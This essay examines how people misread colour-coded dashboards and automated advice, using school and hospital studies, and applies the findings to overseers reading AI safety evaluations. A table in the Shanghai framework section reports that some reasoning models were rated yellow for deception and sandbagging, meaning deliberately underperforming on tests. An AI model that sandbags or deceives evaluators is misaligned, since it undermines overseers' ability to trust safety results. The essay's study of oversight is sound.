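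The researchers expected colours to make people overvalue reductions in risk that cross from one colour to another. They based this on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people tend to base decisions more on the gist of information ("it went from red to yellow") than on exact figures. They ran two randomised controlled studies, which measured participants' choices between options and how much they would be willing to pay. They tested both the usual matrix, with a single colour in each cell, and a version in which a cell could contain two colours.

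The results supported the prediction, although the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Participants' decisions were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another, even where this was not the best use of effort. The bias was stronger in people who were good with numbers, and may have been absent in the others. Sutherland and Protopopescu point out that highly numerate people are also the most likely to use risk matrices. They recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

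Under AILuminate's thresholds, such a bias could lead an overseer to fund the less effective of two projects. Cutting one model's rate of violating answers from 3.1 to 2.9 per cent prevents 24 violations in 12,000 answers and raises its grade from Fair to Good. Cutting another model's rate from 2.9 to 1.1 per cent prevents 216 but leaves its grade at Good. An overseer with money for only one project should normally choose the second, which prevents nine times as many violations, but the change of grade makes the first look like the greater achievement. Schools face a similar temptation to concentrate on pupils just below a pass mark.

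Applying this finding to AILuminate is an inference, since the experiments used coloured risk matrices and AILuminate's grades are words. The inference is fairly plausible because the effect concerns how people read a scale. If the effect applies to these grades, a technical background will not protect overseers and may make them more susceptible.

Readers are sometimes right to care about a boundary, though. If a model must stay under restrictions until its violation rate is below 3 per cent, a drop from 3.1 to 2.9 per cent allows the restrictions to end, and a further drop to 1.1 per cent has no such effect. The bias is a problem when the boundary exists only on the display, or when readers treat the consequence of crossing it as a measure of how much safer the model has become.

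Sharp boundaries between bands are probably a bigger problem for safety displays than the particular colours used. Well-known studies suggested that people do worse on tests after briefly seeing red, but the scoping review *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* counted 50 results from this research, of which 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed.

### Greenbrook: what happened when a school used colours

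Experiments can isolate the effect of colour, but they cannot show how an organisation uses coloured data over time. *Data Use for What and for Whom?* (Evans, 2015) examines this at an American primary school it calls Greenbrook. During the 2013–14 school year, Evans and her fellow researchers observed 23 meetings where two teams of three teachers discussed their pupils' results. They also interviewed all six teachers, an instructional coach and two administrators.

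The results came from a reading test that counted the words each child read aloud correctly in one minute. A computer system compared the scores with those of children across the country and coloured each child's row in a table. Rows were red for children below the 10th percentile, yellow for those between the 10th and 25th, and green for the rest.

Meetings followed a fixed routine. The principal or the coach handed out the table and started at the bottom, with the lowest-scoring child. The coach named the children marked red, and the staff answered with labels such as "SPED" for special education. The team then assigned the red children without such a label to a reading specialist, a computer program or their usual teacher, and picked a few green children for more challenging work. The team usually mentioned fewer than half of the children. One team spent 44 minutes on this routine in September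 and 12 in April.

Because of the colours, children marked red got most of the attention. There was an argument for this, since teachers worried about these children and felt responsible for them, and only they could get the school's extra reading lessons. The teachers also thought the test was fairly good at finding the weakest readers.

But the colours displaced other information in the teams' discussions. Evans found that the teams rarely if ever discussed the actual scores, what a child was good or bad at, or what the extra lessons consisted of. They never mentioned most of the yellow and green children. Staff made sure the red children were tested every week, but hardly ever discussed whether those children were improving.

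In private, five of the six teachers questioned whether a test of reading speed was the right basis for these decisions. One had a pupil whose stutter lowered his score, and several had pupils who read fluently but understood little of what they read. The teachers seldom raised these doubts at the meetings, where the principal was present and nobody asked for their opinion. When one teacher did object that a boy with a good score "doesn't understand anything he is reading", the coach agreed and the group moved on.

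None of these teachers had decided what the colours meant. The test system set the cut-offs, state and district policies required extra help for pupils who were far behind, and the principal and the coach applied the rules. Evans argues that the colours were supposed to help teachers interpret the data but became the interpretation.

A score or colour could decide what support a child received, even when staff judged the child's needs differently. A teacher, the coach and an administrator all thought a boy called Hugo was bright enough for the more challenging group, and the teacher could point to his good work in class, but he went to remedial lessons because his score was too low. Mary, who was in the gifted programme, was struggling in some subjects, and staff suspected a learning disability, but she did not qualify for specialist help because she was rated yellow, not red.

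On three occasions, pupils changed colour although their scores had not changed. One boy was yellow because he had missed a fixed target. The school psychologist then showed his teacher the same results by national percentile, and none of her pupils was yellow. "So there is no one in my room to worry about," she said, and the team did not discuss the boy again. In the other two cases, the principal had found a report that assessed children still learning English by a different standard. Most of those who had been red turned yellow or green and no longer qualified for weekly tests or extra lessons. Their teachers agreed that a different standard was fairer, but argued that the children still needed help with English.

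AILuminate could produce the same situation because it sets one grade by a fixed standard and the rest by comparison with other systems. Neither standard is wrong, but staff at Greenbrook thought the new colour meant the child had changed, when only the comparison had changed.

Evans studied one school and had no comparison group that used the same data without colours. School policy gave extra lessons to children below a certain percentile, so Hugo might have ended up in the same remedial group if teachers had used a plain black-and-white list with the same cut-off. The colours also did not fully determine who got extra lessons. At the start of the year, one team had about 16 red children and 11 places, and the teachers allocated the places largely on their own judgment. A rule that can override a teacher's opinion can also be useful, because teachers can be wrong about children or have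 favourites. At Greenbrook, however, the result of a one-minute test took precedence over the judgment of several experienced people who agreed with each other and had other evidence.

The finding most likely to apply to AI overseers is that people can miss the chance to share what they know when a meeting is organised around colours. A release committee that starts with the red cells and stops when it has dealt with them would closely repeat Greenbrook's meetings. A tester who had noticed something odd about a green result might never get to mention it. This is an inference, since no study has tested it on such a committee, but the problem depends on how meetings work and very little on anything specific to children or reading.

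### Colours without definitions

Greenbrook's staff at least shared one colour scheme with known cut-offs. That isn't always the case in hospitals. Kuznetsova, Frits and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards*, compared the dashboards that ten Harvard-affiliated hospitals used to monitor patient safety. The dashboards had 28 measures on average, ranging from 7 to 84.

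| Feature | Hospitals out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Colours for good and bad performance | 9 |
| A key to the colours | 7 |
| Trend lines | 6 |
| Explicit targets | 5 |
| Comparison with a benchmark | 5 |
| A full set of definitions of the measures | 2 |

At least two hospitals used colours without a key, and at least seven coloured measures that they had not fully defined. A reader of such a display can see that a number is bad but cannot find out exactly what it counts. The colour schemes also differed between hospitals. Some used blue for good results and orange for bad, which helps colour-blind people but could confuse a doctor who had moved from a hospital that used green and red.

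Kuznetsova and colleagues looked only at copies of the dashboards, so they could not tell whether anyone misread them or whether patients were harmed as a result. Staff who use a display every day may know the definitions by heart. Outsiders such as board members or regulators are less likely to, since they may see it a few times a year.

### Green, yellow and red zones for AI models

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the traffic-light scheme to AI risks. It covers 18 models and seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion, and attaches an action to each colour. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone as usual while they keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers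 should suspend its development or deployment until they have reduced the risk.

The researchers drew the lines between the zones by working out how each threat could come about, considering where a model operates, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model would have to be capable of. Red lines are outcomes that the researchers consider unacceptable. Yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, are concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. Shanghai AI Lab calls the lines preliminary. Unlike AILuminate's relative grades, the lines do not depend on how other models perform, so a whole generation of models could end up in the red zone.

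None of the 18 models crossed a red line. The summary table places the results of each experiment on a scale of six steps, two for each zone, and several quite different findings ended up on the same step in the yellow zone:

| Experiment | Position in the summary table | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Lower yellow | Most models were in the yellow zone |
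| Knowledge of biological and chemical hazards | Lower yellow | They could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) | Lower yellow | In the wider area of deception, most models were green and some reasoning models yellow |

An overseer should respond differently to each of these results, but one who saw only three yellow marks would have no reason to. The persuasion results call for safeguards on most models, the deception results for a closer look at particular models, and the biological and chemical results for more investigation, which the researchers say they need before they can claim more.

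Readers in other fields also have trouble with yellow. Leeds University Business School's *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026) reports that red warnings in the UK always cause concern, but that the middle levels are harder to interpret. An amber warning can mean a high chance of moderate harm or a low chance of severe harm, and people tended to worry more about the first. If AI overseers react the same way, they may pay too little attention to a yellow mark for an unlikely catastrophe, the kind of risk many safety evaluations exist to detect.

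No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, so all of them were rated green. But the researchers found that safety scores in this area were gradually declining in newer models, and they thought this deserved more attention. An overseer who checked only the colour would have learned of the trend only after a model had crossed the line, too late for an early warning.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published the next major version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5, with newer models and additional experiments. Its summary table lists the experiments but no longer assigns them to zones. Liu and colleagues report that recent reasoning models are significantly better at persuasion than earlier ones, but a reader cannot tell from the table whether this has moved any of them closer to a red line. The table now uses orange to mark updated or added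 parts, and a reader who remembers the 2025 version could easily mistake the colour for a warning.

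## What teachers notice on a dashboard and how they explain it

Studies of how teachers interpret dashboard results are mostly small. They rely on interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking as they use a dashboard.

### Asking, interpreting, acting and checking

Wise and Jung (2019), in *Teaching with Analytics*, interviewed five university instructors about how they used a dashboard in their own courses. These were all the instructors who used the tool in its first semester at New York University, according to Wise (2019), in *Designing Learning Analytics for Humans with Humans*. One view showed how often each student had opened each course resource, and for how long. Another showed the class's scores on each quiz question. Wise and Jung arranged what the instructors did into a model, which in outline runs:

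ask questions → interpret data → act → check the result

The study splits interpretation into reading and explaining. Reading means finding a pattern that deserves attention, and the instructors needed a reference point to do it. For example, 40 minutes on a text is too little if the instructor expected it to take an hour, but a lot if most of the class took 20 minutes.

Explaining a pattern means working out why it arose and why it matters for the course. The instructors compared the dashboard with other information about a student, considered what was happening in the course at the time, and attributed the result to a cause. Wise reports that these attributions were inconsistent. This could happen because the same record of clicks can have several causes. A student who rarely opens a text may be neglecting it, may have printed it, or may have understood it the first time.

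Some instructors then helped the whole class, helped particular students or revised the course. Others waited to see what would happen, or thought about their teaching without changing anything yet. This makes it hard to evaluate a dashboard by what instructors do after seeing it, because an instructor who does nothing may have ignored the data or thought carefully about it. Wise lists several findings under asking, interpreting and acting, but none under checking the result.

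Although the instructors had been excited about the dashboard beforehand, they struggled to connect its data with their teaching and came to see it as useful but not essential. A study of five people can show that these activities occur, but not how common they are.

### Readers with a question and readers who browse

Wise and Jung found that some instructors came to the dashboard with a specific question, while many had only a general area of curiosity and developed their questions as they explored. Pozdniakov, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Visualization Literacy and Guidance on Teachers’ Dashboard Interpretation*, call these two approaches question-driven and data-driven sensemaking.

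Someone who wants to know whether the class understood question 7 can go straight to that result, but may miss a problem with question 12. Someone who browses may find the problem with question 12, but is also more likely to find patterns that arose by chance. In the main table of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, for example, a reader who compares the newest model with the other five in all eight hazard categories makes 40 comparisons. If nothing had really changed, and each comparison had an independent 5 per cent chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

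1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The real figure would be lower because all the comparisons share the newest model's results. Even so, a reader who browses a large table should expect to find something striking, and should check whether the same pattern appears in other data before explaining it.

Overseers probably include both kinds of reader. Staff who must approve a release have a question to answer, and they also know where to look if they have agreed in advance which results would stop it. A board member who receives a long system card before a meeting is more likely to browse.

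### Roles, emotions and explanations that go too far

Instructional coaches, who help teachers improve their lessons, may look at the same data as teachers with different concerns. For *Making Sense of Sensemaking*, Campos, Ahn and colleagues (2021) interviewed middle-school mathematics teachers and coaches from four US districts and asked them to think aloud as they looked at a dashboard. They found that people in different roles brought different perspectives to the data. To give an invented example, a teacher might recognise a bad result as coming from a lesson that a fire drill interrupted, while a coach might notice that the same topic had gone badly in four other classrooms. Both would be right, but the chart would not show either explanation.

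Campos and colleagues sorted the educators' reactions into emotional, analytical and intentional (about what to do next). Emotions were part of how these educators made sense of the data. Wise and Jung also saw emotional reactions alongside interpretation. This is understandable, since pupils' results also indirectly reflect their teacher's work.

Campos and colleagues' model also includes "overfitting". A statistical model overfits when it follows its data so closely that it treats random variation as part of the pattern. Teachers do something similar when they give an explanation that goes beyond what the data can support. Pozdniakov and colleagues recorded an example, although they did not call it overfitting. One participant saw that a group of students had not taken part in an activity and suggested that they were unwilling, adding "I think it's their attitude". The dashboard showed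 who had spoken to whom and how far each group had got in a shared document, but it had no data on students' attitudes.

This participant was looking at a simulated lesson and presumably had never met the students, whereas a teacher who had taught that group for a term might have had good grounds for the remark.

### What instructors bring to the data

Lin and Chailis (2026), in *Exploring Instructors' Interpretation Patterns with Feedback Dashboards*, counted how often instructors drew on four kinds of prior knowledge. They interviewed 13 instructors at a university in Singapore, each with at least five semesters of teaching experience, while the instructors looked at a dashboard of students' ratings and comments on their own courses. Knowledge of the context, such as how the course worked, came up 82 times, knowledge of the students 53 times, and knowledge of teaching methods and of statistics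 20 times each. Context and students made up 77 per cent of the total.

Lin and Chailis also identified ten strategies that the instructors used to interpret the data:

| Strategy | Times coded |
|---|---|
| Attributing a result to a cause | 56 |
| Stating a personal position | 51 |
| Recalling past events | 48 |
| Describing the data | 42 |
| Evaluating | 29 |
| Asking questions | 25 |
| Stating an intention or purpose | 19 |
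| Taking another person's perspective | 14 |
| Comparing | 12 |
| Triangulating (checking against other evidence) | 6 |

The instructors proposed causes about nine times as often as they checked one piece of evidence against another. The interviewers may have widened this gap by asking participants how they would interpret the data and whether they were forming hypotheses. The subject may have widened it too, since most people have opinions about criticism of their own work. Lin and Chailis call the results preliminary and did not test whether any of the explanations were correct.

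AlZoubi and Baran (2024), in *A Closer Look at Instructor Use and Sensemaking Processes of Analytics Dashboards*, also studied a dashboard that showed instructors data about their own teaching. Cameras recorded classes at a public university in the American Midwest, software analysed the sound and video, and 15 engineering instructors received the results. AlZoubi and Baran found that the instructors' past experiences influenced how they used the dashboard and what they did afterwards.

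Prior knowledge can be wrong, and correcting it is one of the best reasons to have a dashboard. AlZoubi and Baran point out that instructors do not remember many details of what students did in class, so an automatic record can supply them. For this to work, instructors have to treat a surprising result as a reason to doubt their memory, not just use their memory to explain the result away. AlZoubi and Baran recommend training in reading data, practice in noticing what happens in a classroom, and regular sessions in which someone helps instructors interpret their results.

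### Skill at reading charts

Pozdniakov and colleagues tested whether skill at reading charts, or visualisation literacy, changes how teachers interpret a dashboard. They also tested whether the design of the dashboard can help. Their participants were 23 university teachers with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The teachers looked at data from online lessons in which students worked in small groups, and each teacher used three dashboards:

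- an unguided dashboard, with four types of chart and no help in reading them
- a lightly guided one, which used teachers' own questions as titles, highlighted some data in colour and summarised students' behaviour in text
- a more heavily guided one, which placed the text summaries directly beneath the network diagrams they described and added more highlighting

The researchers varied the order of the dashboards and used different lesson data each time. With each dashboard, the teachers answered six questions while thinking aloud, which produced 414 responses. Afterwards they took a standard test of 53 multiple-choice questions about charts. The researchers split them at the median score into 12 teachers with lower visualisation literacy and 11 with higher.

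| What the researchers coded | Lower literacy (12 teachers) | Higher literacy (11 teachers) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, with no judgment | 86 | 34 |
| Judgment with some explanation | 116 | 133 |
| Fuller argument with more than one explanation | 14 | 31 |
| Comparison within one chart | 72 | 57 |
| Comparison across several charts | 76 | 95 |
| Reference to colour | 22 | 14 |

Teachers with lower literacy interpreted the data less deeply, and the difference was large (0.64 standard deviations). They more often used a single chart, relied on colour and only described the data. One chose a group because it "has no red dots". Teachers with higher literacy tended to combine charts and consider alternatives. The statistical method could not show whether the difference in the number of charts was significant.

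Yet visualisation literacy did not predict correct answers. The choice of questions may partly explain this. For five of the six, teachers could find the answer on the display, often from a single chart. One example was which group a particular tutor had spent the most time with. For the sixth, they had to say which groups might be having trouble with the activity. This question is the most like those that teachers and overseers face, but the researchers left it out of the accuracy analysis because it had no single correct answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether people who interpret a dashboard more deeply also judge better.

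Guidance did not lead either group to interpret the dashboard more deeply. It may have helped teachers find correct answers, though the evidence is weak. Compared with the unguided dashboard, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high with light guidance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 3.52) and 1.8 times as high with heavier guidance (0.99 to 3.32). For a teacher who got 70 per cent of the answers right without guidance, these ratios would mean scores of about 82 and 81 per cent. Only the first result is statistically significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.55 for the second, but the interval implies about 0.06, so 0.55 looks like a misprint.

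Pozdniakov and colleagues conclude that some guidance helps but too much can distract. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because the two guided versions performed almost identically, though only one reached statistical significance. Teachers also worked faster with more guidance, taking on average 15 per cent less time per task with the light version and 25 per cent less with the heavier one. An earlier experiment with alerting and advising dashboards did find deeper interpretation, so the effect of guidance remains unsettled.

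During the design stage, teachers tried the lightly guided version in real lessons, and some mistook two charts of the same data for separate sources of evidence. AILuminate's overall grade and its hazard grades also come from the same responses. An overseer who sees "Good" overall and for most hazards could easily think that a second test had confirmed the first.

### Whether teachers' characteristics explain the differences

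Teachers vary widely in how they use dashboards. *How Teacher Characteristics Relate to How Teachers Use Dashboards* (van Leeuwen, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues, 2021) reports two case studies in schools that examined teachers' experience, age, gender and self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their own ability. To the researchers' surprise, none of these was associated with dashboard use. Campos and colleagues, however, found that novice and expert teachers used different strategies to interpret the data.

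These findings conflict less than they seem to, because using a dashboard is different from interpreting it. An experienced teacher and a beginner might check a display and act on it equally often, but give different explanations for what they see. Small case studies can also miss real relationships. In a sample of 30 teachers, for instance, a correlation between experience and use would have to exceed 0.36 to be statistically significant. Van Leeuwen, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues describe their paper as a first step.

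Age and years of service are also crude measures of what a person can do. Pozdniakov and colleagues measured chart-reading skill and found a large difference in depth. Li, Jung and Wise (2025), in *How instructors use learning analytics*, interviewed 13 instructors who all had experience with analytics and still found two distinct profiles of use, one of which prioritized monitoring students' engagement. The paper's subtitle describes the role of pedagogy as pivotal. Role, approach to teaching and chart-reading skill therefore seem more likely than age or gender to explain the differences between teachers, but the evidence is thin. Leiden University, describing a 2022–2026 research project on dashboards in primary schools, says that little is known about which teacher characteristics are crucial.

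### What this suggests about readers of AI scores

Of the inferences that these studies allow about AI overseers, the most secure is that overseers will explain scores with beliefs they already hold, because a summary rarely contains enough information to choose between explanations. Bayes' rule shows why two careful readers may continue to disagree:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds compare two explanations of a result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score fell in long simulated conversations, but OpenAI did not find a matching fall in its online experiments. The model may have become less safe in long conversations, or the simulated conversations may have been unlike real ones.

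Suppose the published results are equally probable under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the scores don't change anyone's estimate. Two overseers who began 80 and 20 per cent sure that the model had become less safe remain exactly that sure. If both then read the failed conversations and find evidence that is eight times as probable under that explanation as under the other, their estimates rise to 97 and 67 per cent. They still disagree about how likely it is, but both now think the model has probably become less safe.

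Technical skill may not prevent overseers from misreading scores. If they resemble the teachers in the chart-reading experiment, those who are good with charts will give fuller explanations, but the experiment did not show that their explanations will be more accurate. An overseer's role may also affect what they notice and how they explain it. A tester who ran the self-harm conversations and a board member who compares several companies would notice different things in the same table, and someone who spent months building the model might find a bad result painful and be quick to blame the test.

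The comparison between teachers and AI overseers is weakest in what each knows beyond the data. A teacher who sees a low score may know that the child was ill that week, has just changed schools or always does badly in timed tests. That knowledge can be biased, but the teacher can check the score against it. Most overseers have no similar knowledge of an AI model. They may fall back on their opinion of the company that built it, or of AI in general, which does little to explain why one score fell.

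Testers come closest to having a teacher's knowledge. SecureBio's staff noticed the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because they knew how earlier models had behaved under the same conditions. But a teacher usually has the same pupils for a year, while OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card in August 2026 and released GPT-6.2 in November. What a tester learned about the older model may not be true of the newer one.

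## What alerts and ready-made verdicts do to judgment

Overseers who don't know a model well may want a display that points out the problem. Busy teachers often want the same from their dashboards, which can vary in how much of that work they do.

Suppose a pair of children in the fractions lesson needs more and more attempts at each task. With a mirroring dashboard, the teacher has to open the right chart, notice that the number is high, work out why and decide whether to go over. An alerting dashboard puts an exclamation mark beside the pair, so the teacher can start by working out why they are struggling. An advising dashboard might add that the two children have not mastered simplifying fractions and therefore get stuck on adding them. Van Leeuwen and Rummel also describe an intervening dashboard, which sends prompts directly to the pupils.

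Most tables in OpenAI's system cards are mirroring displays. A red cell works as an alert, and the Shanghai laboratory's zones come close to advice because each colour has an action attached. An AILuminate grade gives a verdict without an explanation. When a display marks only some items, readers may assume that someone has checked the unmarked ones and found them safe.

Van Leeuwen and Rummel used drawn scenes of a classroom to ask ten primary-school teachers what they thought of each type. The teachers generally accepted mirroring but disagreed about the other types. Several asked what the advice was based on, and one insisted that "it is most important that the teacher remains in control". Another was happy to help groups in the order their alerts appeared, because the first group "simply were first in line". When many groups needed help at once, teachers who disliked giving up control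 found it understandable to let the software take over for a while.

### Two experiments in which every alert was right

These interviews led van Leeuwen and Rummel to follow up an experiment from 2019. In that experiment, 53 trainee or newly qualified primary teachers each looked at eight invented classrooms on a mirroring, alerting or advising dashboard. Each classroom had five pairs of children. In six classrooms, one pair had a problem, such as being stuck on the mathematics or hardly talking to each other. In the other two, no pair did. The teachers had to name the pair with a problem or say there was none, and could take up to seven minutes. In the 2022 follow-up, 35 similar teachers did the same task with a mirroring or an advising dashboard, but had only 50 seconds per classroom.

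| Experiment | Dashboard | Correct out of 8 | Effort (1–9) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, up to 7 minutes | Mirroring | 6.50 | 3.65 | 7.12 |
| 2019, up to 7 minutes | Alerting | 6.82 | 3.65 | 7.15 |
| 2019, up to 7 minutes | Advising | 7.11 | 3.07 | 7.55 |
| 2022, 50 seconds | Mirroring | 6.65 | 4.52 | 6.74 |
| 2022, 50 seconds | Advising | 7.50 | 2.77 | 7.94 |

None of the differences in the 2019 rows is statistically significant. In 2022, teachers with advice found significantly more problems, with less effort and more confidence. Van Leeuwen and Rummel conclude that advice helps when teachers are short of time.

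That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because neither experiment varied the time limit and it rests on comparing two separate samples. In 2022, teachers with the mirroring dashboard did no worse in 50 seconds than their 2019 counterparts had with seven minutes, perhaps because the 2019 teachers used only about a minute on average. Advice beat mirroring by 0.61 cases in 2019 and 0.85 in 2022, but the samples are too small to show whether those advantages differ. Advice may have helped a little in both experiments. The experiments differed more clearly in how the task felt. Teachers without advice in 2022 reported more effort and less confidence than those in 2019, although they were just as accurate.

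For AI oversight, the most important limit is that the alerts, shown as exclamation marks, flagged every real problem and nothing else. A teacher who ignored the charts and followed the display would have scored eight out of eight in either experiment, so doubting the display could only lower a teacher's score. The experiments therefore cannot show whether teachers would have found a problem the software missed.

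The studies do show that teachers kept looking at the pairs that weren't flagged. In 2019, teachers with alerts or advice opened the pages of nearly four pairs out of five on average, against about three for those with the mirroring dashboard, though this difference could be chance. Van Leeuwen and Rummel (2020), in *Comparing teachers' use of mirroring and advising dashboards*, report that teachers with advice usually began with the flagged pair and then looked at as much of the others' work as they could. Teachers with the mirroring dashboard usually began with overviews of the class and did not always have time for individual pairs. An alert can thus give teachers some time to look at other pairs. The studies can't show whether teachers examine an unflagged pair as critically as a flagged one, because the unflagged pairs had no problems for them to miss.

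### Better explanations with less evidence

In the 2019 experiment, researchers also scored teachers' written explanations of the problems they found, on a scale from bare description to an argument that also ruled out an alternative. Teachers given advice scored higher than teachers with the mirroring dashboard, but cited less of the data as evidence. The two groups were about equally confident in their explanations.

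The advice may have freed teachers to think about what the data meant. But it already contained a judgment and a reason for it, so a teacher who only reworded it would also have scored well, and we cannot tell from the experiment which happened. Pozdniakov and colleagues, whose guidance only highlighted and summarised the data, found no deeper interpretation among teachers.

The teachers did not always follow the advice, however. When teachers with advice picked the right pair, about 23 per cent of their answers named a different type of problem from the one the researchers had intended. Many of these disagreements concerned talk. The dashboard showed how much noise each child made but not what the child said, and some teachers suspected that a talkative pair was chatting or quarrelling when, according to the advice, the problem was the mathematics. The researchers had invented the pairs,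 so they counted these answers as departures from the intended one. In a real classroom, a teacher with the same doubt would have good reason to go and listen to the pair.

### Groups that looked healthy

An older simulation is more relevant to the problem of a missing warning. Van Leeuwen, Janssen and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting teachers in guiding collaborating students*, replayed the online work of real secondary-school groups to 28 teachers and student teachers, who could send messages as if the lesson were live. Each session lasted eight minutes and showed five groups at once. Half the participants also had two mirroring tools. One was a pie chart of how much each student had typed, and the other was a line beside the chat that moved one way when students agreed and the other when they disagreed.

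The pie chart seems to have worked. The full account in *Teacher Regulation of CSCL* (van Leeuwen, 2015), a thesis on computer-supported collaborative learning, reports that participants with the tools gave significantly lower marks to groups with unequal participation in all four sessions. Participants without the tools did so in only two.

The line beside the chat did not help participants find poor discussions. The researchers had chosen one group as a problem because its members agreed about everything and never examined an idea critically. Participants praised this group with or without the tools, and one who could see the line called it "Great, polite and critical". Van Leeuwen suggests that they did not regard a lack of disagreement as a problem. The tool showed this lack, but only someone who expected a good discussion to include some disagreement would have found it worrying. Similarly,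 an AI safety score that stays near perfect for one model after another could mean that the test has become too easy. To suspect this, an overseer would have to know what scores a working test normally produces.

*Teacher regulation of cognitive activities during student collaboration* (van Leeuwen, Janssen and colleagues, 2015) reports a second simulation, in which the tools covered the content of students' work. According to the thesis, 40 education students had to find four troubled groups. Those with the tools found 2.1 on average and those without found 1.9, which is no real difference. But participants with the tools sent more messages (5.4 per session, compared with 3.3). When they had identified a troubled group, they wrote to it about its problem in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for the others.

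*Learning analytics to support teachers during synchronous CSCL* (van Leeuwen, 2015) describes three ways such tools may affect teachers. They may reduce the information load, change what teachers attend to, and increase teachers' confidence. The second simulation fits the last of these, although it did not measure confidence. If a display makes people readier to act but no better at finding problems, its value depends on whether they were already right. A release committee might approve a model more readily because it had a dashboard, even if its members understood the model no better.

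One of the four troubled groups was far ahead on the progress chart because its members had copied text from the sources, so someone who saw only the chart would have ranked that group first. Participants could read both the text and the chart, and in that session they gave the troubled groups lower marks whether or not they had the tools.

### What people do with wrong advice

Other researchers have deliberately given teachers and tutors wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise, which is specific and credits effort. Participants judged 20 replies under each condition. An AI model labeled 16 of them correctly and four incorrectly. The first five labels were always correct so that participants wouldn't lose trust in the system early on.

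The table gives the tutors' accuracy. The figures for correct labels follow from the other two columns, which Chen and colleagues report.

| What the tutors saw | Accuracy where the label was correct | Accuracy where the label was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| Label | 79% | 34% | 70% |
| Label with written reasons | 85% | 25% | 73% |

The first row covers the same kinds of reply, judged without labels, and suggests that the ones the AI got wrong were also harder for people. Labels made tutors more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Written reasons strengthened both effects, because they made tutors follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

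Yet the tutors lost accuracy mainly by ignoring correct labels. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, so anyone who accepted every label would have been more accurate than the tutors in every condition. The online recruits followed the labels more often and were more accurate overall than the tutors (75 against 71 per cent), but they also made more errors when the AI was wrong. Telling people to be more sceptical would therefore have helped them with the four replies the AI labelled wrongly and probably hurt them with the sixteen it labelled correctly.

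Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied overly harsh and overly generous marks separately. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, telling some that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. A list stated which of the five answers were right, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 in the other, making it too generous.

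When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' final marks were still off by an average of about 1.4 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's, although they had the evidence for the fair mark. With statistical controls, the error was 22 per cent larger under the AI label. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Overly generous results are the greatest concern for an overseer, and for those the study found no evidence that people defer more to an AI than to a colleague. No group graded without a suggested mark, so the study can't show how far the suggestion itself pulled teachers away from the fair mark.

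BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which radiologists looked for cancer with the help of an AI. When the AI's result was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 22 per cent among the less experienced radiologists, and to 45 per cent among the very experienced.

Vicente et al. (2025) gave some of 86 medical students advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of tissue sample and right about the others. These students made more errors on that type than students without advice, and still did after the advice stopped. If the same happens with safety tests, an overseer who works for years with a test that misses one kind of failure may learn to overlook that kind even when not using the test.

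### When flags cost more than they save

A missing flag could affect judgment less than wrong advice, which gives the reader false information. A missing flag leads to an error only if the reader assumes that no flag means no problem. None of these studies measured the effect of missing flags, but a simple calculation shows how much would depend on the size of this effect.

Let h be the share of failures that the flags catch, and c the share of the remaining failures that readers find for themselves. If readers accept every correct flag, then:

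share of failures found = h + (1 − h)c

Suppose readers without flags find 80 per cent of failures. The table shows what they would find with flags that catch 75 or 60 per cent. The 45 and 22 per cent are the radiologists' figures, borrowed for illustration, and all the other values are invented.

| Share of unflagged failures that readers find (c) | Total found if flags catch 75% | Total found if flags catch 60% |
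|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 92% |
| 45% | 86% | 78% |
| 22% | 80.5% | 69% |
| 10% | 77.5% | 64% |

Flags that catch 75 per cent of failures are a clear gain if readers stay as alert as before. They reduce the total found only if readers find fewer than a fifth of the unflagged failures, so even a drop as severe as the less experienced radiologists' would leave the total roughly unchanged. With flags that catch 60 per cent, the total falls below the original 80 per cent if readers find fewer than half of the unflagged failures. If the flags alone catch more failures than readers found unaided, adding them cannot reduce the total, however careless readers become.

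This is a fairly strong case for flags, but the 95 per cent in the top row is too high. Failures that software misses are often harder for people to find too, as the tutors' results suggest. Readers who find 80 per cent of failures overall might find 90 per cent of those the flags also catch and only 50 per cent of the rest. The total would then be 87.5 per cent, even if the flags didn't reduce the readers' attention.

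The calculation also counts all failures equally. Flags could raise the total from 80 to 86 per cent and still do harm if readers stopped finding the most serious failures. This could well happen in AI safety, because designers set flags for the failures they expect. Greenbrook's meetings show how low c can fall when a group organises its work around the colours.

### Why a clean safety result is weak evidence

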